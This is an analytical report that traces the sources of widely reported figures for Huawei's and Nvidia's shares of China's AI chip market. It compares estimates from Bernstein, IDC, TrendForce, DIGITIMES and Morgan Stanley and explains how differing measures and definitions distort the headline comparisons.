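An extra billion dollars in Nvidia sales would raise its share by almost half but barely change Huawei's, so the 8% is much more sensitive to forecasting errors than the 50%. Nvidia would need about $10 billion in additional sales to match Huawei, so Bernstein could be badly wrong about Nvidia and still be right that Huawei would lead.

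The forecast for AMD is harder to explain. In July 2025 Bernstein expected AMD to sell around $1 billion in China that year, but the 2026 chart shows $3.0 billion, 50% more than Nvidia. Both companies need American licences for their advanced chips, so American policy alone probably doesn't explain why AMD's sales would triple while Nvidia's collapsed. Bernstein may have expected Beijing to be more tolerant of AMD, or AMD to have a suitable chip ready to ship. If AMD sold only $1 billion, the market would shrink to $22.2 billion and Huawei's share would rise to 55%.

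The Chinese figures depend on how fast factories could increase production. In the forecast, Chinese supply grows by only about a fifth in 2026, from $16 billion to $19 billion, then more than doubles in each of the next two years. Huawei was short of both silicon and high-bandwidth memory (the stacks beside the processor dies). Zuhair wrote that Huawei planned to address the silicon shortage by building its own factories with local governments and companies such as SMIC, and that Bernstein expected all the supply constraints to be solved eventually. The constraints would mostly remain in 2026, so the 50% forecast depended on Huawei maintaining its existing output rather than increasing it sharply.

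### No public revision during 2026

Bernstein published further research on Chinese chips after December 2025, but no public account of it contains a new market-share forecast for 2026. Bernstein's January outlook for the year, *China Semiconductors* (2026), was more upbeat about manufacturing. Bernstein wrote that the domestic supply of advanced chips should "start to grow exponentially", and recommended the shares of Hygon and Cambricon, on which it had been neutral the previous July.

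In May the firm responded to a new Huawei plan for improving chips by stacking circuits and shortening the delays between them. Lin, Ma and Cui (2026) called it a breakthrough in *China Semis*, but didn't think it would let China catch up with the world's leading chipmakers yet. They expected it to help Cambricon and Hygon too, but warned that both would face stiffer competition from Huawei. If anything, that points to a larger share for Huawei among the Chinese suppliers. The note gives no numbers for this, and most of the plan's targets are years away.

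A month later the Associated Press was still citing 8% and 50% for 2026. By then the estimate for 2025 had been lowered to about 40%, so journalists had access to newer work by Bernstein than TMTPost's summary, and the revision had apparently left the 2026 figures unchanged. Bernstein may have sent its clients a later update that no journalist reported. If it didn't, the numbers that Kuai Keji published in October as Huawei's and Nvidia's current shares were ten months old and didn't reflect either company's 2026 sales. Nvidia's licensed sales in its third quarter alone were $2.4 billion, more than Bernstein had forecast for the whole year.

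## Where the starting points of 95% and 3% come from

Bernstein's forecast is the source for only half of the October comparison, and the 2022 shares of 95% for Nvidia and 3% for Huawei come from elsewhere. Jensen Huang had been quoting the 95% figure since at least May 2025 without saying what it measured. Searches in Chinese and English found no source for the 3% figure older than the October reports.

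### Huang's 95%

The earliest known use of the 95% figure dates from 21 May 2025, when Huang took journalists' questions at Computex, a computer trade show in Taipei. He said he thought the export controls were wrong, and cited Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market as evidence. He said that "Nvidia's market share in China was nearly 95%" four years earlier, at the start of the Biden administration, and was now only 50%, with Chinese technology making up the rest. The quotation is from the lightly edited transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*.

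Two days earlier, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), he had made the same case in dollars. He valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and said Nvidia had given up $15 billion in sales. He gave no market share in that part of the interview.

In later statements, Huang kept the 95% but changed the figure it fell to. By October 2025 he was describing a fall from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). In the Associated Press interview that ABC News quoted in June 2026, he said Nvidia had "about 95% market share" before the export controls. "Nearly" and "about" suggest that he was giving a round number from memory. Reuters dropped the qualifier on the day of the Computex session, giving a plain 95% in a report that Arab News ran as *Nvidia says US export controls on AI to China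 were 'a failure'* (2025). By October 2026 Kuai Keji was using the verb 独占, "to have all to oneself", for Nvidia's 95%.

None of the three statements includes a source, a measure or a definition of the market. Journalists defined the market themselves. SiliconANGLE (2025) said the Computex quotation was about AI chips, which is a reasonable reading because Huang had just been talking about the H20. The DoNews columnist later narrowed the market to chips for training AI models, where Nvidia was probably strongest.

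Huang may have meant shares of units sold, though the evidence is slight. Right after giving the two shares, he said Nvidia also had to sell weaker chips in China, so its average selling price was lower too and it had lost a lot of revenue. He presented the lower prices as a further loss, whereas a revenue share would already reflect them. But he was speaking off the cuff and may not have had any particular measure in mind.

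It is also unclear what period the 50% covers. Washington had banned the H20 a few weeks before he spoke, leaving Nvidia very little to sell to Chinese data centres, so he can't have meant half of current sales when he said "today". He may have meant the months before the ban, or the chips already in use. Bernstein's estimate for 2024, the last full year before the ban, was much higher, at 66%.

Huang had a reason to describe a steep fall, since he wanted the controls lifted and was arguing that they had only helped Chinese chipmakers. His starting date also helps his argument. Biden took office in January 2021, but the ban on chips like the A100 came 21 months later, in October 2022, so it can't have caused any loss of share before then.

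### From 2021 to 2022

At Computex, Huang dated the 95% share to early 2021, but the October 2026 reports give it as Nvidia's share in 2022. He later dated it to "before the export control", which fits either year because the first nine months of 2022 also came before the ban. So 2022 isn't necessarily a mistake, but Huang is not known to have named that year.

The later date, 2022, was in print well before October. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*, an article about IDC's count for 2025, called 95% Nvidia's "claimed peak" in 2022 and warned that the claim was hard to verify. The date may have shifted because Huang said "four years ago" in 2025, and a writer counting back four years from 2026 would arrive at 2022. Kuai Keji's item does describe the reversal as taking four years. Alternatively, a writer may have used the year the controls began.

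### Server sales in 2021 and 2022

IDC's figures for accelerated servers, which have added chips for AI and similar work, offer a partial check. *IDC*, a short report by Li Panpan for the Chinese technology news service JW Insights, put sales in China at $6.7 billion in 2022. Servers with graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia makes, accounted for 89% of that, or $6 billion. Servers with other kinds of accelerator made up the remaining 11%, about $700 million. Huawei's Ascend chips belong in this group because they are neural processors rather than GPUs.

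So even if every GPU server in China had contained Nvidia chips, Nvidia's share of the market would have been 89%. In 2021, the date Huang himself gave, it would have been at most 88%. The whole market grew by 24% in 2022 and the non-GPU part by 12%, which implies 2021 sales of about $5.4 billion in total and $625 million for non-GPU servers. Non-GPU servers would then have had nearly 12% of the market that year.

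This doesn't disprove the 95%, because IDC was measuring the price of whole servers. Nvidia's chips are expensive and may make up a larger share of a server's price than other accelerators do. Suppose the accelerators make up 70% of the price of a GPU server and 40% of the price of a non-GPU server. The GPUs would then have been worth $4.2 billion in 2022 and the other accelerators $280 million, which would give GPUs 94% of the spending on chips.

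An analyst could also define the market more narrowly than IDC does. Non-GPU servers include machines with reprogrammable chips, which companies use for tasks such as processing video, and an analyst interested only in AI might leave those out. If about $400 million of the $700 million in non-GPU servers were excluded, the remaining market would be $6.3 billion and GPU servers would have 95% of it. Either way, Nvidia would need to have supplied almost every GPU for Huang's figure to hold. His figure is therefore best read as the top of a plausible range, and a share in the high eighties is at least as likely if the market is defined broadly.

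### Huawei's 3%

The 95% figure is Huang's, but the 3% has no named source. It first appears in Kuai Keji's item of 3 October 2026, which gives both 2022 shares in a separate paragraph without a source. Five days later, Kuai Keji repeated the 2022 shares and the current ones in a single paragraph, under the vague credit it had previously used only for the current shares. This makes the 2022 shares seem to come from the unnamed institutions and Huawei Connect too, but nothing else supports that.

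A writer may have worked out the 3% from the 95% by assuming that Huawei had most of what Nvidia left. This is a guess, but the two numbers look more like round figures chosen for contrast than the result of a count. They add up to 98%, which leaves only 2% for AMD, Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu, Alibaba and every other seller. In IDC's figures for the same year, servers without any GPU already make up 11% of the market.

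The only other figure found for Huawei's share of the whole market in 2022 is about 10%, roughly three times as high. It comes from Adrian (2025), *Global and China AI Server Market Size*, which puts the share of Huawei's cards a little lower in the first half of 2023. The source is weak. The article appeared on a circuit-board company's website and cites no source for either share. It is dated September 2025 but was evidently written in 2023, since it treats the end of 2022 as the latest data. Adrian took the server figures from IDC, so the shares may also come from IDC, probably from its count of cards.

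The 3% and the 10% could both be right if the 3% is a share of revenue and the 10% is a share of cards. The average Huawei card would then have to cost about 28% as much as the average card from other sellers, which is possible because Huawei's range at the time included small, cheap cards for running models as well as large ones for training them. The 3% also fits within IDC's server figures, as it would mean about $200 million of Ascend servers, a little under a third of the non-GPU group. A low figure is also plausible because American sanctions had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and it had not yet built up production in China.

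Huawei's 2022 share could also be very high, depending on which part of the market is counted. Architects' Tech Alliance's *How Huawei's Ascend Chips Capture 79% of China's AI Compute Market*, a repost that cites an unnamed financial news report, says that Ascend chips were in use in 28 Chinese cities that year and had about 79% of the market for "smart-compute centres". These are AI computing centres that local governments often sponsor, and they are only one part of the market. The big internet companies, which bought most of Nvidia's chips, mainly run their own data centres. The 79% is no better documented than the 3%, but a writer who compared it with the same later figure of 50% could have reported that Huawei's share had fallen sharply.

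### Joining unlike series

A change in market share is meaningful only if both shares were measured the same way. In the earlier two-firm example, Firm B had 62.5% of revenue and 40% of chips in the same year. Someone who used its revenue share for one year and its chip share for the next would report a fall of 22.5 points, even if neither share had changed.

In the October comparison, Nvidia's starting figure of 95% is a chief executive's recollection, probably about 2021, with no stated measure. Its end figure is a brokerage's forecast of revenue for a year that hadn't ended. The origin of Huawei's starting figure of 3% is unknown. Nvidia's apparent fall of 87 points and Huawei's apparent rise of 47 points therefore mix real changes in the market with differences in definition, and the two can be separated only with series that use one method throughout.

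There are three such series, but none covers all of 2022 to 2026. The IDC figures for 2026 are the ones Reuters saw and 凤凰网 relayed in *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026).

| Series | Measure | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 reports | Mixed | 95% in 2022, 8% in 2026 | 3% in 2022, 50% in 2026 |
| Huang at Computex | Not stated | Nearly 95% in early 2021, 50% in May 2025 | None given |
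| Bernstein | Revenue | 66% in 2024, 8% in 2026 (forecast) | About 40% in 2025, 50% in 2026 (forecast) |
| IDC | Cards shipped | 55% in 2025, 34% in the first half of 2026 | 20% in 2025, 28% in the first half of 2026 |

In Bernstein's series, Nvidia's share falls by 58 points in two years, two-thirds of the drop reported in the news. Bernstein's two published estimates for 2023 extend the series back another year, though less precisely. They put the combined share of all Chinese suppliers at 17% or 19%. Nvidia therefore had at most 83%, so its fall to 8% would be at most 75 points. Huawei had less than 19%, so its rise to 50% would be more than 31 points, or at least about two-thirds of the reported 47.

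Most of Nvidia's fall in this series is a forecast, however. Its share fell 26 points between 2024 and 2025, from 66% to about 40%, and Bernstein expected it to fall another 32 points in 2026. Even the 26-point drop is uncertain, because the 66% comes from the same early summary as the 54% for 2025, which Bernstein seems to have revised later.

The changes in IDC's series are smaller, partly because it covers a much shorter time. Nvidia lost 21 points between 2025 and the first half of 2026, and Huawei gained 8. If Adrian's 10% for Huawei in 2022 comes from IDC's card count, Huawei gained 18 points in that series, from 10% to 28%, which is less than two-fifths of the gain in the news. Nvidia would then have had at most 90% of the cards in 2022, so its fall to 34% would be at most 56 points.

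The starting point affects Huawei's apparent growth even more when a writer expresses it as a multiple. A rise from 3% to 50% is almost seventeenfold, while a rise from 10% to 50% is fivefold. From 10% to IDC's 28%, Huawei's share would have nearly tripled.

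## IDC's count of chips shipped

Nvidia was still the largest seller of AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count. Reuters reported the figures on 13 October, ten days after Kuai Keji reported an 8% share for Nvidia. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026), on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives a full account of the Reuters story. Sellers shipped a total of 2.008 million accelerators in China in those six months. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000.

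In April, Reuters had reported IDC's count for the whole of 2025. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia’s lead shrinks* (Pan and Chen, 2026) gives total shipments of about 4 million cards, of which Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million, or 41%.

| Seller | Cards in 2025 | Share | Cards in first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
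| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | about 141,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 82,000 | 2% | about 60,000 | 3% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% | not reported | – |
| All others | about 259,000 | 6% | about 377,000, including AMD | 19% |

The numbers marked "about" are calculated from percentages. Some secondary accounts contain minor errors. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* lists 256,000 cards for T-Head instead of 265,000.

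Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than they had a year earlier, but their growth varied. Cambricon shipped nearly as many cards in six months as in all of 2025. T-Head shipped only slightly more than half its 2025 total in the same six months, so it has barely grown from last year's average pace.

The last row of the table, which combines AMD and the smaller Chinese suppliers, is harder to interpret. Their share was about 10% in 2025 and 19% in the first half of 2026. 中金在线's *AI芯片行业* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese finance site, puts the domestic share for the half-year at about 64%. Since Nvidia had 34%, that would leave about 2% for AMD and 17% for the smaller Chinese suppliers. But only six of the 11 tracked companies are missing from the table. If they all rank below Hygon, they would need to average almost 3% each, which is possible but would be a coincidence.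 AMD's share may have been more than 2%, in which case the domestic share was below 64%.

If the 64% is right, though, Huawei's share of all Chinese suppliers' shipments fell from 49% in 2025 to about 44%. Huawei was gaining on Nvidia, but the other Chinese suppliers' combined shipments were growing faster than Huawei's.

### What IDC counts

IDC's full definitions are not public, so this account of its method relies on press reports and IDC's other research. The figures cover accelerators for data centres, which TechNode describes as chips for training and running models. A small card that only runs finished models therefore counts as one unit, the same as a large training chip that costs many times more.

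The unit is less clear. Pan and Chen wrote of "cards" in one sentence and "chips" in another, and called the whole the "AI accelerator server market". This wording suggests that IDC counts the accelerators inside the servers that manufacturers deliver. If so, a chip would enter the count when its server ships, perhaps months after Nvidia or Huawei sold it. IDC would also leave out a workstation card in a desktop computer, but might include the same card in a server. None of the reports settles either point.

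IDC also separates GPUs from other accelerators, as it does in its worldwide server research. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reported $87.4 billion in revenue from GPU servers. Servers with other accelerators brought in $27.5 billion, more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *IDC数据：全球服务器市场规模2026Q2达1663亿美元，创历史新高* (2026).

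Non-GPU shipments in China exceeded GPU shipments for the first time in the first half of 2026, at 1.016 million units against 991,000. Non-GPU shipments had risen by almost 80% in a year, while GPU shipments had fallen by 26%. This split puts Nvidia and Huawei in different groups but doesn't separate foreign from Chinese suppliers, because Chinese companies such as MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also make GPUs. Nvidia was also losing share to other GPU makers. It had about 90% of GPU shipments in the first half of 2025 and 68% a year later.

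劉 reports that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon together had 95% of the non-GPU market, which would be 965,000 units. But their individual shares add up to only about 890,000 units, or at most 924,000 (91%) allowing for rounding. The 95% may be based on a different measure, or Reuters or IDC may have made a small error. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between Nvidia and Huawei.

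### Nvidia's 678,000 units

Nvidia's total is surprisingly high given how little it could sell in China. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC did not say which products the total includes, or whether the B200 and B300 are among them. These are advanced Blackwell chips that the US does not allow Nvidia to sell in China.

The H200 can't explain much of it. Deliveries were still tiny in the spring, and Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies could order the chip only for specific institutions and uses. Even if all ten approved buyers had each received 10,000 H200s by the end of June, which is more than the evidence suggests, the total would be only 100,000.

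The H20 is a better candidate. Washington banned it only from April to July 2025. Beijing then discouraged new orders, but buyers and server makers may still have had stocks. If IDC counts chips when the finished server ships, H20s that Nvidia sold in early 2025 could appear in the figures for 2026. The same delay would help explain why Nvidia's total held up fairly well in the second half of 2025, after the ban.

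Nvidia also sells smaller cards for running models, and selling many of these would raise its unit count without adding much revenue. The B30, a cheaper chip that Bernstein expected Nvidia to launch in China in September 2025, would have had this effect, but it isn't clear how many Nvidia sold. A third possibility is that IDC counted some chips that entered China without a licence.

AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), a post on an investment group's blog, states that the B200 and B300 are missing from IDC's data and that this explains a 9% drop in GPU shipments. But the 9% is IDC's forecast for the whole year, and the drop in the first half was 26%. The post is therefore poor evidence about which chips IDC counted.

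### Half-year figures for 2025

Combining IDC's two reports shows how quickly the gap closed. The October report gives each company's change from the first half of 2025, which is enough to work out its shipments in that period. Subtracting those shipments from the company's 2025 total in the April report gives its shipments in the second half.

Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000, which implies 1.21 million in the first half of 2025 (678,000 ÷ 0.56). That leaves 0.99 million of that year's 2.2 million for the second half.

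AdValorem gives Huawei's increase as 86%. Dividing 572,000 by 1.86 gives 308,000 chips for the first half of 2025, which agrees with the "just over 300,000" in other accounts of the Reuters story. That leaves 504,000 of the 2025 total for the second half.

The same method works for the whole market. Shipments in the first half of 2025 would have been 1.34 million GPUs and about 0.56 million other accelerators, a total of 1.90 million. The sellers' figures for the full year add up to 4.01 million, which leaves 2.11 million for the second half.

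| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sellers | 1.90 million | 2.11 million | 2.01 million |
| Nvidia | 1.21 million | 0.99 million | 0.68 million |
| Huawei | 0.31 million | 0.50 million | 0.57 million |
| Nvidia's share | 64% | 47% | 34% |
| Huawei's share | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Nvidia's lead in units | 0.90 million | 0.49 million | 0.11 million |

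Rounding makes some of these figures uncertain. Nvidia's 2025 total is given only to the nearest 100,000, so its second-half shipments could be from 0.93 million to 1.05 million. Huawei's figures would barely change if its shipments in the first half of 2025 were exactly 300,000. A more serious risk is that IDC revised its 2025 figures between April and October, or counted cards in one report and chips in the other, because the subtraction would then mix two series.

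If the series do match, Huawei's growth slowed sharply. Its shipments rose by 64% from the first half of 2025 to the second, but by only 13% in the next six months. Nvidia's shipments fell by 18% and then by nearly a third over the same two periods.

Nvidia's lead over Huawei shrank by about 380,000 units between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. More than four-fifths of that change came from Nvidia shipping 312,000 fewer units, and the rest from Huawei shipping 68,000 more.

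### When Huawei might pass Nvidia

If the trend was steady, Huawei's rate of shipments may have passed Nvidia's before the end of June 2026. If each half-year total is taken as the pace in the middle of that period, Nvidia's lead was 486,000 units per half-year at the start of October 2025 and 106,000 at the start of April 2026. Shrinking at the same rate, the lead would have reached zero in late May. Nvidia could still have shipped more over January to June as a whole because its shipments were larger in the early months.

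This calculation is rough, because shipments that depend on two governments' decisions rarely change at a steady rate. IDC's own forecast for 2026 also implied the opposite trend. It expected total shipments to grow by 19% for the year and GPU shipments to fall by 9%. Since GPU shipments fell by 26% in the first half, IDC must have expected them to recover in the second.

The known GPU sellers shipped about 2.56 million cards in 2025, and smaller companies probably bring the total to around 2.6 million. A 9% fall would make the 2026 total about 2.37 million. Since 0.99 million shipped in the first half, the recovery would bring second-half shipments to an estimated 1.38 million, 39% more than in the first.

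If Nvidia kept its 68% of GPU shipments, it would ship about 940,000 units in the second half. The forecast includes about 1.39 million other accelerators, and Huawei's current 56% share of those would be 780,000, so Nvidia would still lead. Huawei would pass Nvidia only if Nvidia's share of GPU shipments fell below about 57%, which is plausible after a drop from 90% to 68% in one year.

IDC made this forecast before Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Nvidia's third-quarter sales of $2.4 billion would count towards the second half, but there may be few sales after that. The result could also depend on whether IDC counts the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong as shipped to China, which alone would nearly match Nvidia's total for the first half.

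### The October figures as shares of units

The 8% reported for Nvidia can't be its share of units in 2026 if IDC's count is roughly right. Nvidia had shipped 678,000 accelerators by the end of June. For that to be 8% of the year's total, the market would have to reach 8.5 million units, more than double its size in 2025. IDC forecast about 4.8 million. On that forecast, Nvidia would have 14% of the year's units even if it shipped nothing after June.

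Huawei's 50% is also very unlikely as a share of units. Half of 4.8 million is 2.4 million, so Huawei would have to ship about 1.8 million accelerators in the second half of the year, more than three times as many as in the first. Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's production for the full year is 1.5 million chips, which would be 31% of IDC's forecast market.

None of this contradicts the figures as shares of revenue, which is what Bernstein was forecasting. Huawei would have led by revenue in the first half if its average price was at least 19% higher than Nvidia's, which is possible if many of Nvidia's 678,000 units were small, cheap cards. Huawei may also have been shipping more chips each month than Nvidia by mid-September, when Xu spoke.

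## What other analysts estimate

Other analysts put the Chinese suppliers' combined share in 2026 at anywhere from under 10% to nearly 90%, mostly because they define the market differently. Few publish a share for Huawei alone. Bernstein is the only one known to have forecast both 50% for Huawei and 8% for Nvidia.

### TrendForce's 50% and 90%

In August 2026 news sites reported that Chinese suppliers would take about 90% of China's AI chip market that year, leaving about 10% for Nvidia and AMD together. The forecast comes from *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, which the Taipei research firm TrendForce published on 10 August. It covers only the high-end market, which presumably excludes small cards for running models. The percentages are probably shares of chips shipped rather than revenue, since TrendForce also expected shipments of Chinese high-end chips to grow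 by more than 83%.

News reports soon left out the forecast's restriction to high-end chips. *Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia* (MPAK, 2026), on the Russian site iXBT, applied the forecast to the whole Chinese AI market. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market* likewise put Chinese products at around 90% of all AI chips.

Eight months earlier, TrendForce's *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) had forecast that domestic chips would take only about 50% of the high-end market in 2026, and imports such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325 nearly 30%. The remaining 20% or so probably consists of chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves.

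TrendForce listed those chips separately in June 2026, in the outlook for AI servers that Deng reported in the South China Morning Post. It expected Chinese chip companies' share to rise from 46% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, the share of internet companies' own designs to rise from 20% to 23%, and foreign suppliers' share to fall from 34% to 21%. If the December forecast used the same three groups, it gave all Chinese chips about 70%, and TrendForce's forecast for 2026 then rose to 79% and later to nearly 90%. That would be a much smaller revision than the rise from 50% to 90% in the headline figures.

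Most of that revision came from lower expectations for imports. Suppose 100 chips were sold in China in 2025, 66 of them Chinese and 34 foreign, as in the June split. In December TrendForce expected the market to grow by over 60% in 2026, which would mean about 112 Chinese chips and 48 foreign ones. In August it expected Chinese shipments to grow by 83%, to 121. If those are 90% of the market, about 13 chips would be foreign. The forecast therefore rose by 9 for Chinese chips and fell by 35 for foreign ones.

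This reconstruction is rough because it combines server figures with chip figures, but it fits TrendForce's explanation. The firm assumed in its December forecast that H200 sales would go ahead, but by August it considered successful H200 shipments into China "highly uncertain".

TrendForce had overestimated foreign suppliers before. In May 2025 it expected their share of the AI server market to fall from 63% in 2024 to about 42% in 2025, with 40% for local chip suppliers, according to *China's AI Server Market to See Rise in Local Chip Share* (2025). It later put foreign suppliers' 2025 share at 34%.

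Two articles could lead readers to attribute other firms' numbers to TrendForce. One of them, Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, puts the August forecast beside a table of 2025 shipments that is labelled as TrendForce data but matches IDC's numbers. A reader who treated the table and the forecast as one series would think Nvidia and AMD's share was falling from 59% to 10% in a year, but TrendForce's own 2025 figure for foreign suppliers was 34%.

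The other article, TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*, repeats Bernstein's forecast for Nvidia and Huawei. It isn't a separate forecast, because it was written by TrendForce's news service, which works independently of the firm's researchers.

The same article summarises a Bloomberg survey of Chinese executives, who said that domestic chips accounted for 30% of their accelerator budgets and that they expected this share to be 46% over the next 12 months. These percentages are far below most estimates of the domestic share. But a survey may give a small company's answer as much weight as a large one's, and a budget can include Nvidia chips that the company never manages to buy.

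### DIGITIMES and Goldman Sachs

The July 2026 report that China's domestic share "tops 50%" was also a forecast. The phrase comes from the English headline on Li's article in DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade paper. A day earlier, the paper had published a Chinese version, *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026), whose title says that the local share is expected to pass 50% in 2026. The Chinese version credits this forecast, which is based on shipments, to the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which had compiled notes from a Chinese conference on AI computing. DIGITIMES had not counted shipments itself, and its English headline presented the forecast as fact, much as the headlines about Xu Zhijun's remark did.

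The forecast was cautious, because Chinese suppliers already accounted for 41% of the units IDC counted in 2025 and about 64% in the first half of 2026.

One of DIGITIMES's own forecasts contains another 50% figure for Huawei. In April, *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese suppliers would ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, 136% more than the year before, and that Huawei would take more than 50% of the "domestic market".

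That phrase could mean everything sold in China or only what Chinese suppliers sell. The second reading is more likely, because the report's subtitle gives Huawei's share of over 50% after the 2.12 million Chinese units. It also fits better with IDC's figure of 49% for Huawei's share of Chinese suppliers' shipments in 2025. On this reading, Huawei would ship at least 1.06 million high-end chips, but its share of the whole market would be lower. If Huawei had exactly half of Chinese suppliers' shipments, it would have 45% of the whole market if foreign suppliers had 10%, and about 40% if they had 21%.

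The DIGITIMES forecast also gives Huawei about half, but it doesn't confirm Bernstein's, because DIGITIMES counted chips, probably from Chinese suppliers only, while Bernstein added up all sellers' revenue.

### Morgan Stanley's sales forecasts

The investment bank Morgan Stanley, like Bernstein, measures the market in money. It expected Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware summarised. Bernstein's figure was similar, at about $19 billion.

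Cambricon may account for a large part of the gap. In *China's AI Accelerators* (26 April 2026), Morgan Stanley forecast that Cambricon's revenue would more than triple in 2026 to 20.9 billion yuan, or about $3.0 billion at seven yuan to the dollar, the rate the bank used for its chip prices. Bernstein forecast $2.1 billion, and the average analyst forecast at the time of Morgan Stanley's report was about $2.0 billion.

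Public accounts of Morgan Stanley's work give no matching figure for foreign sales in 2026, so they aren't enough to calculate a domestic share for that year. Using Bernstein's $5 billion for AMD and Nvidia as the foreign figure would give a domestic share of 81%, close to Bernstein's 79%.

The better-known 86% is the domestic self-sufficiency rate the bank forecast for 2030 in the April report, along with a market of $67 billion. Self-sufficiency usually means domestic supply divided by demand, so in a shortage it is lower than the domestic share of sales, as in Bernstein's figures for 2025.

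Morgan Stanley has also changed these forecasts considerably. Wallstreetcn's *Where are the opportunities for AI GPUs in China* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the bank raised its forecast of China's AI GPU revenue in 2026 from 94 billion to 113 billion yuan, about $16 billion, and expected self-sufficiency of 50% in 2027. If the $16 billion was for Chinese suppliers only, the forecast then rose another 30% in less than five months.

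By July 2026 the bank had cut its forecast of self-sufficiency in 2030 from 86% to about 70%, according to Wallstreetcn. The 86% figure was therefore out of date before the October reports appeared. The new forecast put the 2030 market at about $91 billion, with Chinese suppliers providing $64 billion, up from the $58 billion implied in April. The remaining demand, which foreign suppliers would meet or which would go unmet, nearly tripled from $9 billion to $27 billion.

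### The claim that Huawei will reach 60%

Mujtaba wrote in *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, on the technology site Wccftech, that Huawei would have 60% of China's AI market by the end of 2026. He quoted a sentence from the Financial Times as his source, but in that sentence the newspaper wrote that Huawei would capture the largest share of the market, "with sales jumping by at least 60 per cent". The 60% is the growth in Huawei's sales, from a reported $7.5 billion in 2025 to an expected $12 billion. Mujtaba almost certainly misread it as the size of the market share mentioned earlier in the sentence.

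The other numbers in his article don't support a 60% share either. If Huawei's $12 billion were 60% of the market, the market would total $20 billion, but he also quoted Morgan Stanley's estimate of $21 billion for domestic suppliers alone. Huawei's sales would be 57% of that, which is close to 60% by coincidence. Adding Bernstein's figure of $5 billion for foreign sales would make Huawei's share of the whole market 46%.

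### Market figures of the kind found in prospectuses

When Chinese chip designers such as Moore Threads, Biren and Kunlunxin list their shares, they describe their market in a prospectus, often with figures from the consulting firm Frost & Sullivan. Similar figures appear in the financial press without a source. The November 2026 commentary on 中金在线, for example, includes several series with historical data up to 2024 and forecasts for 2025 to 2029, a common format in prospectuses. Its writer credited only "public information", so the series can't be tied to a particular company or to Frost & Sullivan.

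One commentary puts China's AI chip market at 323.6 billion yuan in 2025 and 447.4 billion in 2026, or about $46 billion and $64 billion. The 2026 figure is more than two and a half times the sales in Bernstein's forecast. The commentary describes demand from data centres and from "edge" devices, which run AI models outside data centres, so the total may include chips for cameras, cars and phones. Huawei's $12.1 billion in Bernstein's forecast would be 19% of this market.

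Another series covers only general-purpose GPUs and puts the domestic share at 3.6% in 2024, 6.5% in 2025 and 9.6% in 2026, by far the lowest figure for 2026. The series leaves out most of the main Chinese products, because Huawei, Cambricon and Kunlunxin make other kinds of accelerator. The forecast also seems to date from 2025, before the full drop in Nvidia's sales. IDC counted 32% of GPU shipments in the first half of 2026 as coming from sellers other than Nvidia, including AMD.

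Analysts don't agree on which chips are GPUs. Morgan Stanley's price table classes T-Head's main accelerator as a general-purpose GPU, while IDC puts T-Head in the non-GPU group. If IDC counted T-Head's roughly 141,000 cards as GPUs, its half-year totals would be 1.13 million GPUs and 0.88 million other accelerators, reversing its finding that GPUs had fallen behind. Morgan Stanley also classes Huawei's 950PR inconsistently, as a GPU in the price table and as a more specialised chip elsewhere in the same report.

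The commentary gives three figures for 2026 without reconciling them: a domestic share of 9.6% for general-purpose GPUs, a self-sufficiency rate of "over 40%", and a domestic share of about 64% for the first half of the year.

### The estimates compared

| Analyst and date | Period | Measure | Market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, December 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | Revenue | AI chips | Huawei 50%, Nvidia 8%, all Chinese suppliers about 79% |
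| IDC, October 2026 | First half of 2026 (estimate) | Units | Data-centre accelerators | Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28%, all Chinese suppliers about 64% |
| TrendForce, May 2025 | 2025 (forecast) | Not stated | AI servers | Foreign suppliers 42%, Chinese chip companies 40% |
| TrendForce, December 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | Not stated | High-end AI chips | Domestic chips about 50%, probably without internet companies' own; imports nearly 30% |
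| TrendForce, June 2026 | 2026 (forecast) | Not stated | AI servers | All Chinese suppliers 79%, foreign suppliers 21% |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | 2026 (forecast) | Probably units | High-end AI chips | All Chinese suppliers nearly 90% |
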